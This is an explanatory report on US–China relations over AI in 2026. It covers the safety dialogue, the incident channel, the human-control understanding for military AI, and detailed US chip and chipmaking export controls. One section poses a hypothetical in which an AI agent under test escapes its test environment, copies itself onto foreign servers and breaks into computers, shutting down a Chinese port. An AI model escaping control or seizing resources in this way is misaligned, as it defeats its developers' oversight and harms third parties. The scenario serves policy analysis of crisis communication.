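# US–China competition over AI rules, and whether safety talks can coexist with restrictions on Chinese military access to AI

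## How the United States came to talk with China about AI while restricting its access

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the advanced computer chips that AI systems run on, and in 2026 it also opened official talks with China about dangers from AI that both countries face. The Trump administration describes the wider relationship as a race for supremacy, including influence over whose rules other countries adopt. Its officials say the talks can proceed despite the race and the restrictions. Others doubt this, some because they fear the talks could weaken the restrictions and some because they fear the restrictions could undermine the talks.

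The two policies overlapped in November 2026. On Monday 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, filed a rule that limits Chinese companies' use of American AI chips outside China. (An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad.) The rule took effect on Thursday 19 November, according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That day, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. It was their third meeting of the year, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and they expected to meet again in Miami in December.

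Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said this had "nothing to do with competition". Xinhua reported no such agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump had rejected global regulation of AI on the Thursday.

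Beijing had protested against the chip rule that Tuesday. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called it economic coercion and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Neither ministry mentioned the AI talks, and Xi still met Trump two days later. Perhaps the Chinese government accepts that talks and restrictions will run side by side, but it also had other reasons to meet, including tariffs.

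### The two tracks

The *safety track* consists of official US–China talks on AI risks that both countries face, such as misuse by non-state groups, accidents and loss of human control. The *restriction track* consists of US measures that limit Chinese access to advanced AI chips, computing power, chipmaking tools and models.

*Separation* is the policy of keeping AI talks and access restrictions independent, so that neither is a condition for the other or a concession in it. American officials followed this policy in New York on 20 September 2026, when they met a Chinese delegation to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Beijing has sought to reopen those controls more consistently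 than any other issue.

*Linkage*, the opposite of separation, means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. China would be practising linkage if it refused to attend the next round of AI talks until BIS withdrew the November rule. So would the United States if it offered to license a better chip in return for a Chinese promise to report AI accidents. Linkage does not have to be announced. An official who delays a new control for a month to avoid spoiling a summit has linked the two issues, whatever the stated policy. One government can declare separation on its own, but the issues stay separate only if the other government also avoids linking them.

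The format of the talks makes it easy to link one issue to another. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* before the talks that the New York agenda covered AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues in the same multi-hour meetings. Officials can declare that chips are not up for negotiation, but they are bargaining over tariffs and minerals with the same counterparts.

The administration's preferred term for AI is "super intelligence", or SI, though researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. The administration calls the talks that the presidents agreed on in September the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China calls them the AI Dialogue.

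### Why chips matter, and why AI counts as dual-use

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by repeatedly adjusting those numbers until its outputs improve, and each round of adjustment takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. The American company Nvidia sells chips for this purpose that carry out thousands of multiplications at once. Developers wire tens of thousands of these chips together for a single training run, which can last for months. Running the finished model also takes chips, and more of them as more people use it. Catalini and Rugaber point out in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT* that Nvidia's hardware powers the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers.

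A developer with weaker chips can still build a strong model, but needs more chips, more electricity and more time. When chip controls work, they do so by making development slower and more expensive, and even a few months of delay can matter. Earlier in 2026, the US Commerce Department estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind *frontier models*, the most capable ones at a given time. But industry leaders increasingly call the two countries neck and neck, according to the Reuters explainer *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (The Straits Times, 2026).

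Chips also suit export control because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Customs officers can count chips at a border, but they cannot stop the spread of research ideas or of an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Border checks also miss *remote access*, in which a company rents computing power on chips in another country, and *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Washington and Beijing now have disputes over both remote access and distillation.

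Governments call a technology dual-use when it has both civilian and military purposes, and AI is an unusually broad case. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank to fix can also find them for an attacker. Software that recognises objects in photographs can sort parcels or identify vehicles from the air. A chip used for civilian work can be switched to military work without the exporter knowing. China's policy of *military-civil fusion*, which draws on civilian companies and universities for military technology, makes American officials even less willing to be reassured by a buyer's civilian status. As a result, controls that Washington justifies by citing the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, affect Chinese technology companies in general. Guo was partly protesting this on 17 November when he accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national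 security and suppressing China's high-tech industries.

The same property gives the two governments something to talk about. The Straits Times describes a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation, leaving a government minutes to decide whether the other side has attacked. Security experts from both countries have proposed red lines around nuclear systems and a hotline for such cases. A technical lead does not protect a country from this kind of accident, since its own system might malfunction.

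### From the first chip controls to the end of 2025

On 7 October 2022, under President Joe Biden, BIS began to require licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips, and it made those licences very hard to get. BIS gave military reasons, including China's use of advanced computing to develop weapons. Three weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies, rather than aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead, as it once had. The aims of denying technology to the PLA and keeping American industry in front have been mixed together ever since. Catalini and Rugaber, for instance, describe the purpose of the controls as protecting US companies' lead and do not mention the Chinese military.

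BIS widened the controls on 17 October 2023. On 15 November, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. The governments held one round of talks before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by the Chinese Foreign Ministry. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese protested against American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

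The presidents got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was a single sentence of principle, with no way to check that either side kept to it. On 2 December BIS tightened the controls again, restricting the specialised memory that AI chips need and adding about 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to its blacklist. The Biden administration had therefore already held talks with China and tightened controls within weeks of each other.

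Scholars and former officials kept up their own contacts in these years, known as track II dialogue. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who had by then spent seven years in such a dialogue on AI and national security, discusses the case for sustained talks despite the rivalry.

Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, and the official AI talks did not resume that year. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes the next talks, in September 2026, as the first of his administration. Meanwhile, the administration both tightened and loosened restrictions on chip sales. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits for China, then let them resume that summer. In May it withdrew a Biden rule that would have put most of the world under a licensing system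 for AI chips. Late in the year Trump decided to allow sales to China of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, despite objections in Washington that this would strengthen Chinese AI.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a trade truce. China suspended new export controls on rare earths, the metals needed for magnets and electronics. The United States suspended for a year a new rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. This bears directly on whether safety talks can be kept separate from export controls, because the United States used an export control as a concession, although in a trade bargain and not in talks about AI safety.

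Diplomacy on AI safety resumed in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a government dialogue on AI, as China's Foreign Ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they agreed to establish that dialogue and a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

### Who runs what in Washington and Beijing

Bessent's Treasury and Greer's office lead the talks with China. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that the two men were "the point guys on China". In 2024, by contrast, the United States sent security officials and diplomats to Geneva. The AI talks of 2026 grew out of the trade negotiations Bessent had been conducting since the spring of 2025 and involve the same people.

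Commerce, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, writes the controls through BIS and in practice decides which companies go on the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to ship sensitive technology to companies on that list. On 13 November 2026, three days before the new chip rule, Bessent complained on television that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and Greer's office had wanted for months to list Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping China obtain Nvidia chips. "But Commerce has the pen," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*). Megaspeed had said the previous December that there was no evidence of such exports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the day before Bessent spoke, over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

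The November rule suggests that the Treasury has a role in both the talks and the restrictions, although on paper these belong to separate departments. When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. An agency rarely credits its own rule to another department, and the wording may partly reflect the quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick. If the statement is accurate, the Treasury's dual role might help keep the talks separate from the restrictions, since the negotiators would know which controls were coming and could keep them out of the discussions. It would also let the same officials weigh a new control against its effect on a summit.

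The Pentagon keeps its own list of companies it judges to be Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Being listed restricts a company's business with the Pentagon and damages its reputation, but does not by itself stop anyone from exporting chips to it. Congress can pass laws that bind all of these agencies. For example, it could amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, to require controls that a president would prefer to relax or trade away. Congress can also investigate, and House Democrats have asked for records on the Megaspeed case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Morrison Foerster's lawyers cite the prospect of intense congressional oversight as part of the background to the November rule.

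Bessent's Chinese counterpart is He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic and trade negotiations with the United States. He Lifeng and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, sat opposite Bessent and Greer in New York. The Foreign Ministry, which led the Geneva delegation in 2024, still speaks for China on the AI dialogue. The Commerce Ministry responds to American chip rules and runs China's own export controls, including those on rare earths, so any retaliation would probably come from there. None of the four principals in New York was a defence official, although the understanding Bessent announced in November concerns military decisions.

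### Three views of the two tracks

The administration believes it can keep safety talks separate from the restrictions. On this view, both countries want to avoid an AI accident regardless of who is ahead, so neither has a reason to hold up safety talks over chips. Supporters can point to Shenzhen, where the presidents discussed AI safety on the day the new restrictions took effect.

Some critics argue that the talks weaken the restrictions, because officials who want a successful summit may delay or soften controls, and safety knowledge that Americans share may also improve Chinese military systems. The timing of the November rule gives this view weak support. The administration had been considering limits on remote access since at least September but acted only after the Nvidia scandal broke. It may have waited for the sake of the summits, but the delay may equally have come from inside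 the Commerce Department, since Lutnick had reportedly resisted tighter limits on chip sales.

The opposite concern is that the restrictions weaken the talks. A government that sees its industry under attack has less reason to be frank about its own AI failures, and withdrawing from a dialogue is an easy way to retaliate. China's Commerce Ministry came close to this position on 17 November, when it said the chip rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents.

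## What the two governments agreed in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China made two written commitments on AI, to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents. Both date from Xi's visit to Washington in September, and neither is longer than two sentences. Reports of other agreements, including the promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, are based on what Trump and Bessent told interviewers and audiences.

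### Beijing in May

Trump's state visit of 13–15 May was the first by a US president to China in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). On the second day, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The blog post *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as saying it would consist of best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He said the talks were happening because the United States led in AI.

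Bessent also said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch software flaws, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected Google and OpenAI to make leaps in ability like the one he saw in Anthropic's Mythos model.

China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a government dialogue, but neither government used the word "protocol" in its September text on AI. By November, Bessent was speaking of exchanging best practices. The protocol may have become the dialogue, or it may only have been a phrase in an interview.

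The protocol would have been difficult to write in any case. A developer can keep a model from criminals by guarding its parameters against theft and screening customers. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek release open-weight models, which anyone can download, so a protocol based on a literal reading of Bessent's aim would have to limit those releases. Beijing was also unlikely to sign on the terms Bessent described to CNBC. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the arrangement and "roll those out to the world", as The Daily Signal reported.

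### New York and Washington in September

According to Quartz (2026), by July the two governments were planning talks for September, with Bessent leading the American side and the agenda still open. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on creating the warning line, or *incident channel*, when he met He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Chinese state media described the exchanges only as "candid, in-depth and constructive" in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

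The Chinese Commerce Ministry gave more detail four days later. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The New York meeting was the eighth round of those consultations, so China formally placed the AI talks inside the trade negotiations. If the trade talks broke down, the AI talks might have no other forum, though this arrangement does not mean China will demand chips in exchange for safety cooperation.

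Xi was in Washington from Wednesday 23 to Friday 25 September. On the Friday, three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Shortly before midnight, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that did contain one. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its own text on Saturday 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the AI passages from both texts, which are compared below.

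| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
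| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two governments' passages are so similar that officials almost certainly drafted them together. They disagree most clearly on what to call the technology. Berkowitz reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence", but a few hours later the State Council used "AI" throughout its passage, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference is mostly cosmetic, since Trump chose the new term because he dislikes the old one. But it could still cause trouble in the incident channel, because an official who read "SI incident" in the researchers' narrower sense would almost never send a warning.

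The White House was probably overstating when it said the dialogue had been "established". The same fact sheet said that the new Board of Trade, a body for negotiating tariff cuts, had begun operating that week, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Ng reported that China's Commerce Ministry later dated the board's first meeting to 13 November. The two governments may likewise have mainly just decided to hold the dialogue.

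Neither passage has a list of participants, an agenda or a schedule after November, and neither commits a government to limit anything it builds. The stated purpose is to exchange views. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, which CBS News lists separately from the AI channel. Three days after the summit, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

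### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November, nine days before the presidents met again, Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose. Speaking in New York, he said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. Such an exchange would be the most technical work the governments have done together on AI. It might cover how a laboratory checks whether a new model can help someone build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

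There is no public sign that the AI dialogue took place. EconoTimes' *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) noted on 20 November that the dialogue was due by that month, but reported no meeting. Neither government appears to have announced one by early December. This silence is only weak evidence that no meeting took place, since officials may prefer to hold technical talks quietly. But China's Commerce Ministry announced the Board of Trade's video conference within six days, and both governments had set November as the date for the AI exchange, so a meeting would have been easy to announce.

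They could also claim to have met the deadline without one, because the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. That discussion would arguably count as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits, but it would not be an exchange on how to test models.

Reports that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" come from an interview Trump gave NBC on the day of the meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement in its headline, but the remarks it reports show a shared attitude at most. Trump said that both men were strongly interested in the subject and thought it good to have some minimum. He added that they had not gone into what the minimum would be. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

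Bessent was more specific about military decisions, telling CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne. This is the *human-control understanding*, which Bessent called one of the main achievements of the trip.

China does not appear to have confirmed the Shenzhen understanding. Xinhua's official account includes only Xi's general call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi had made the same point in Washington, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The call Xinhua reports is compatible with Bessent's statement, but it concerns AI in general and does not mention armed forces, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's proposal rather than something Trump accepted. By contrast, when Biden and Xi affirmed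 human control over nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024, the Chinese government's own summary repeated the point. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the Lima one because it is not confined to nuclear weapons, but the evidence that China accepted it is weaker.

The gap may exist because Bessent turned a general remark by Xi into a firmer commitment, or because Xi agreed in the room but preferred not to publish a promise about the PLA. The governments could still put the commitment in writing. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

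### What an incident channel has to specify

The incident channel is better documented, since both governments announced it in nearly the same words. But agreeing to have a channel settles very little about how it would work. Berkowitz pointed out soon after the announcement that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

Governments have written rules of this kind for nuclear accidents. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, they adopted a convention on early notification, to which both the United States and China belong. The convention is a useful guide to what the AI channel would need.

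Both sides would have to know when to send an alert. The nuclear convention applies when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. A comparable rule for AI might apply when a developer has lost control of a system that can reach computers abroad. A low threshold would fill the channel with reports of ordinary software faults, which officials would stop reading carefully, but if the threshold were high, the first warning might arrive after the damage. The White House and the State Council wrote only of "incidents". The nearest thing to a public threshold is Bessent's reference in November to serious incidents involving a country's own models, reported in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

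The channel also needs an office to answer messages, and neither government has named one. The person on duty needs enough technical knowledge to understand the message and enough authority to wake the people who can act on it. The US Treasury negotiated the channel but does not normally run the response to a cyberattack. The State Department has a centre that exchanges arms-control notifications around the clock, and the Department of Homeland Security has an agency that defends civilian networks. China might choose its Foreign Ministry, Commerce Ministry or internet regulator.

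Governments can more easily agree on what a message should contain before a crisis than during one. The nuclear convention lists what a government must report, including the time and place of the accident, its probable cause and the expected spread of radiation. For an AI incident, the list might include the model involved, what it can do, when its operator lost control, which internet addresses it is using and what the developer has tried so far. Neither government has published such a list.

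Neither government has published a time limit for replying to a message. Without one, the sender cannot tell whether a delay means the other side is checking the facts, waiting for a superior's permission or preparing to retaliate. Even requiring the receiver to acknowledge a message within 15 minutes, and answer properly later, would remove some of that doubt.

After the first exchange, the two sides would need a procedure for follow-up questions. The nuclear convention requires the reporting country to answer requests for more information as far as it reasonably can. An AI version might also put the technical teams in direct contact and limit how the receiving government may use what it learns, so that the reporting government does not fear punishment for being honest. There is nothing public about such a procedure either.

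Officials may have settled some of these points in private, and they have good reason to keep telephone numbers and duty rosters secret. But private companies build most of the systems in question, and they need to know the threshold for a reportable incident to report the right ones to their governments. It is also doubtful that the channel is open, since in his speech of 10 November Bessent still presented it as something to set up. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Regular test messages would be an easy way to start that habit, and would show whether anybody answers.

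### An example: an agent that escapes

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, and the agent is very good at finding flaws in software. One Saturday night it copies itself out of the test environment onto rented servers in a third country and starts breaking into other computers to get more processing power. Some of those computers belong to a port operator in China, and the port's cranes stop working.

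To Chinese investigators, this would look like an attack by the US government, because the software is American and highly capable, arrived through servers abroad, and has shut down infrastructure that matters to a navy. A working channel could help a great deal here, because an American official could tell Beijing that the agent had escaped from a company, that nobody had ordered the attack, and that the company was trying to shut the agent down. The official could also share the addresses of the servers and the flaws the agent was exploiting, so that Chinese engineers could block the addresses and patch the flaws. Chinese leaders would have a reason to delay any retaliation.

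All of this depends on the company noticing the escape and telling the US government quickly. A company that fears lawsuits or a fall in its share price may spend the first day trying to fix the problem alone, and the channel does not prevent that delay. The channel also cannot stop the agent, because the copies are running in a third country and shutting them down requires help from a government and a hosting company outside the arrangement.

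The Chinese side would also have to believe the message, even though a government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to send the same one. Technical detail can make the message more credible, because an attacker would not willingly reveal the servers and flaws its operation depends on. But American agencies may want to keep some of those flaws secret for their own use, and they would have to decide within hours how much to reveal.

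On 20 November Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. If the roles were reversed and a Chinese agent hit a port in California, officials who hold that view would be inclined to read a Chinese warning as an excuse.

Open-weight models also make it harder to tell which government should report an incident. If a company in Texas downloads a Chinese model, builds an agent on it and loses control of the agent, the developer is Chinese and the operator is American. Bessent described an arrangement in which each country reports incidents involving its own models. In this case that could mean either government, so each might reasonably wait for the other to send the warning.

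### What the human-control understanding leaves open

The example involves a civilian system. For military systems, the governments have only the understanding on human control, and Bessent described it in two ways in one interview. One version covers "any military decisions" that an AI system makes, while the other covers only "major" military actions. He returned to the narrower version at the end, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". It is probably safer to assume the narrower version.

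A nuclear strike or an invasion is clearly "major", but it is much less clear whether the word covers a drone that fires on a patrol boat, an AI system that jams a satellite, or a program that plants malicious code in a power grid for later use. This matters because US and Chinese forces are far more likely to meet in small encounters at sea or in the air than in a planned offensive. The understanding may not apply to those encounters, even though one of them could start a war that neither side wants.

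"Involved" is even looser, because it covers both a commander who studies the evidence and orders a strike and an officer who approves a list of 200 targets drawn up by software, spending a few seconds on each. An engineer who set the conditions for firing a month earlier could also claim to have been involved. Bessent's "launched" leaves another gap, since a human could start an operation and let an AI system choose the targets and decide when to escalate.

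The two governments' earlier positions suggest that neither would accept a strict reading of the understanding. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons by a list of features, including no human intervention throughout the weapon's use and no way to stop it once started, so a weapon with an off switch would not fit the definition. Both governments could probably keep the understanding, as Bessent worded it, without changing any weapon they have or plan to build.

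Even a precise rule would be hard to check. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or a program ordered a launch, because the missile flies the same way in either case. The evidence is in the command software and its logs, which are among the most secret things a military owns. An inspector with access would learn only how the software was set up that day, and the military could change the settings afterwards. The logs can show that an officer pressed a key, but not whether the officer had time to consider the decision.

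An unverifiable promise can still be useful. Officers and officials who distrust automation can cite it in arguments at home, and each government can use it as grounds to complain if the other boasts of a fully autonomous force. Leaders may also keep the promise because they do not want to hand decisions about war to a machine.

But the understanding may make the incident channel less useful. Suppose a Chinese military drone fires on an American ship because of a software fault. Beijing could best calm the situation by saying at once that no human had ordered the shot. If the shot counts as a major military action, however, Beijing would also be admitting that China had broken the understanding, so it might prefer to say nothing or to claim that an officer had been in control.

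## How US rules keep AI technology from the Chinese military

The American restrictions are far more detailed than anything the two governments agreed to in 2026. BIS has built them up since 2022, often to close gaps that chip companies and their customers found in an earlier rule. A few apply only to the PLA and its suppliers, but the broadest apply to every company headquartered in China, including game developers and online retailers.

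| Measure | What brings it into play | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Military end-use and end-user rule | A military buyer or a military purpose | The PLA |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | The Pentagon's judgment of a company | The PLA's suppliers |
| Entity List | BIS has named the company | Particular companies, military or not |
| Chip performance controls | The chip's power and the buyer's location or headquarters | Chinese AI as a whole |
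| Chipmaking equipment controls | What the machine can do and where it is going | Chinese chipmaking as a whole |
| Conditions on H200 sales | An application to sell the chip to China | Chinese AI as a whole, with a ban on military users |
| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | The computing power a data centre supplies to Chinese companies | Chinese AI as a whole |

### From military users to a whole country

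The military end-use and end-user rule is the most direct way to keep technology from the PLA. It restricts exports to military buyers and exports for military purposes, so it can cover a civilian laboratory that works on a weapon. The rule's weakness is that it applies only if the exporter knows about the military connection. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company "has knowledge" under export law even if it is only aware that a violation is likely, and it is presumed to know whatever any of its employees knows. But an American seller can seldom see what a Chinese customer does with a chip a year after delivery.

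The Entity List spares exporters some of that work because BIS names the companies itself. In December 2024, BIS added 140 names, along with a rule aimed at advanced chip production (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The list is less useful against companies that BIS has not noticed or that officials hesitate to name. BIS added Megaspeed and six other firms in Southeast Asia only on 23 November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. Trump said Lutnick might have held back because acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). If so, the delay was a case of linkage, though to relations with Beijing in general rather than to the AI talks.

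Subsidiaries are another weak point, because after the Busan truce BIS suspended the rule covering them. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies matters less for chips, because it does not by itself block exports.

Military-civil fusion undermines all of these tools, because they depend on telling military buyers from civilian ones. Suppose the PLA wants a model that picks out ships in satellite images. It can commission the model from a university, which rents computing power from a commercial cloud company. The cloud company bought its chips to serve online shops, so no military name appears on the export papers, and it may not know what the university is training. BIS could investigate and put the university on the Entity List, but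 the model would already exist by then.

Under a country-wide control, the exporter only needs to establish how powerful the chip is and where the buyer is located or headquartered. Both are much easier to find out than the buyer's intentions. However, the control also stops many sales that have no military connection.

BIS has justified its rules by pointing to how frontier models could help a military. CSET quotes its 2023 reasoning, which lists uses including cyberattacks, automatic target recognition and guidance for hypersonic weapons. Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs wrote in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* that the December 2024 rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, because BIS considered both a substantial risk to national security.

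### How BIS measures a chip

BIS set the present form of the chip control in October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 version had also taken into account how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia had designed chips for China that stayed under that limit. BIS concluded that these chips could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones. It dropped the connection speed and now relies mainly on a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

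TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers in each operation

The score takes bit length into account because chips can calculate with longer or shorter numbers, and shorter ones are quicker to process. A chip that handles 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 1,600 (100 × 16). If it can also handle 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, that score is 1,600 too. When the results differ, the highest counts.

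The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The H20, the weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, has a TPP of 2,368, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. That corresponds to 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H200 is about 6.7 times as powerful on this measure.

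A data-centre chip needs a full licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H200 scores more than three times that, and the H20 about half. Because a buyer could make up for a low TPP by using more chips, BIS added a second measure, performance density. This is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Newer designs fit more computing into each square millimetre, which usually makes them cheaper to run. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a full licence if its density is at least 5.92.

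For a middle category of chips, the exporter must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping to China and wait for an answer. A data-centre chip is in this category if it has a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

The H20 narrowly avoids all these categories. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2 for chips at its level of performance. The H200, with silicon of the same size, has a density of about 19.

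Even so, the H20 needs a licence for sale to China, according to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. The Trump administration introduced that requirement when it stopped H20 sales in April 2025, and kept it when it let sales resume. So a manufacturer may be unable to sell a chip in China even if it designed the chip to fit the published limits.

Putting several weak chips on one circuit board does not get around the limits either, because BIS adds up their performance. Gaming chips never need a full licence under these limits, and they fall into the middle category only if their TPP is 4,800 or more.

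### Machines for making chips

China could also get round the chip controls by making its own chips, so BIS restricts chipmaking machines. The most important are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The control list in the Federal Register (2025) covers all those that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), including the extreme-ultraviolet machines that only ASML builds.

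The main control applies to machines with longer wavelengths only if they meet two conditions. The first is that they can print features of 45 nanometres or less. BIS calculates the smallest feature size by multiplying the wavelength by 0.25 and dividing by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide an angle of light the lens can take in. The most advanced 193-nanometre machines have an aperture of about 1.35, which gives a result of about 36 nanometres, so they meet this condition.

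The second condition concerns overlay, which is how accurately a machine places one layer of a chip on top of another. The main control applies if the error is 1.50 nanometres or less. A separate entry covers machines with an error between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. That entry also covers equipment that raises the output of a covered lithography machine by more than 1 per cent, so a Chinese factory could not easily make up for a shortage of machines by speeding up the ones it has.

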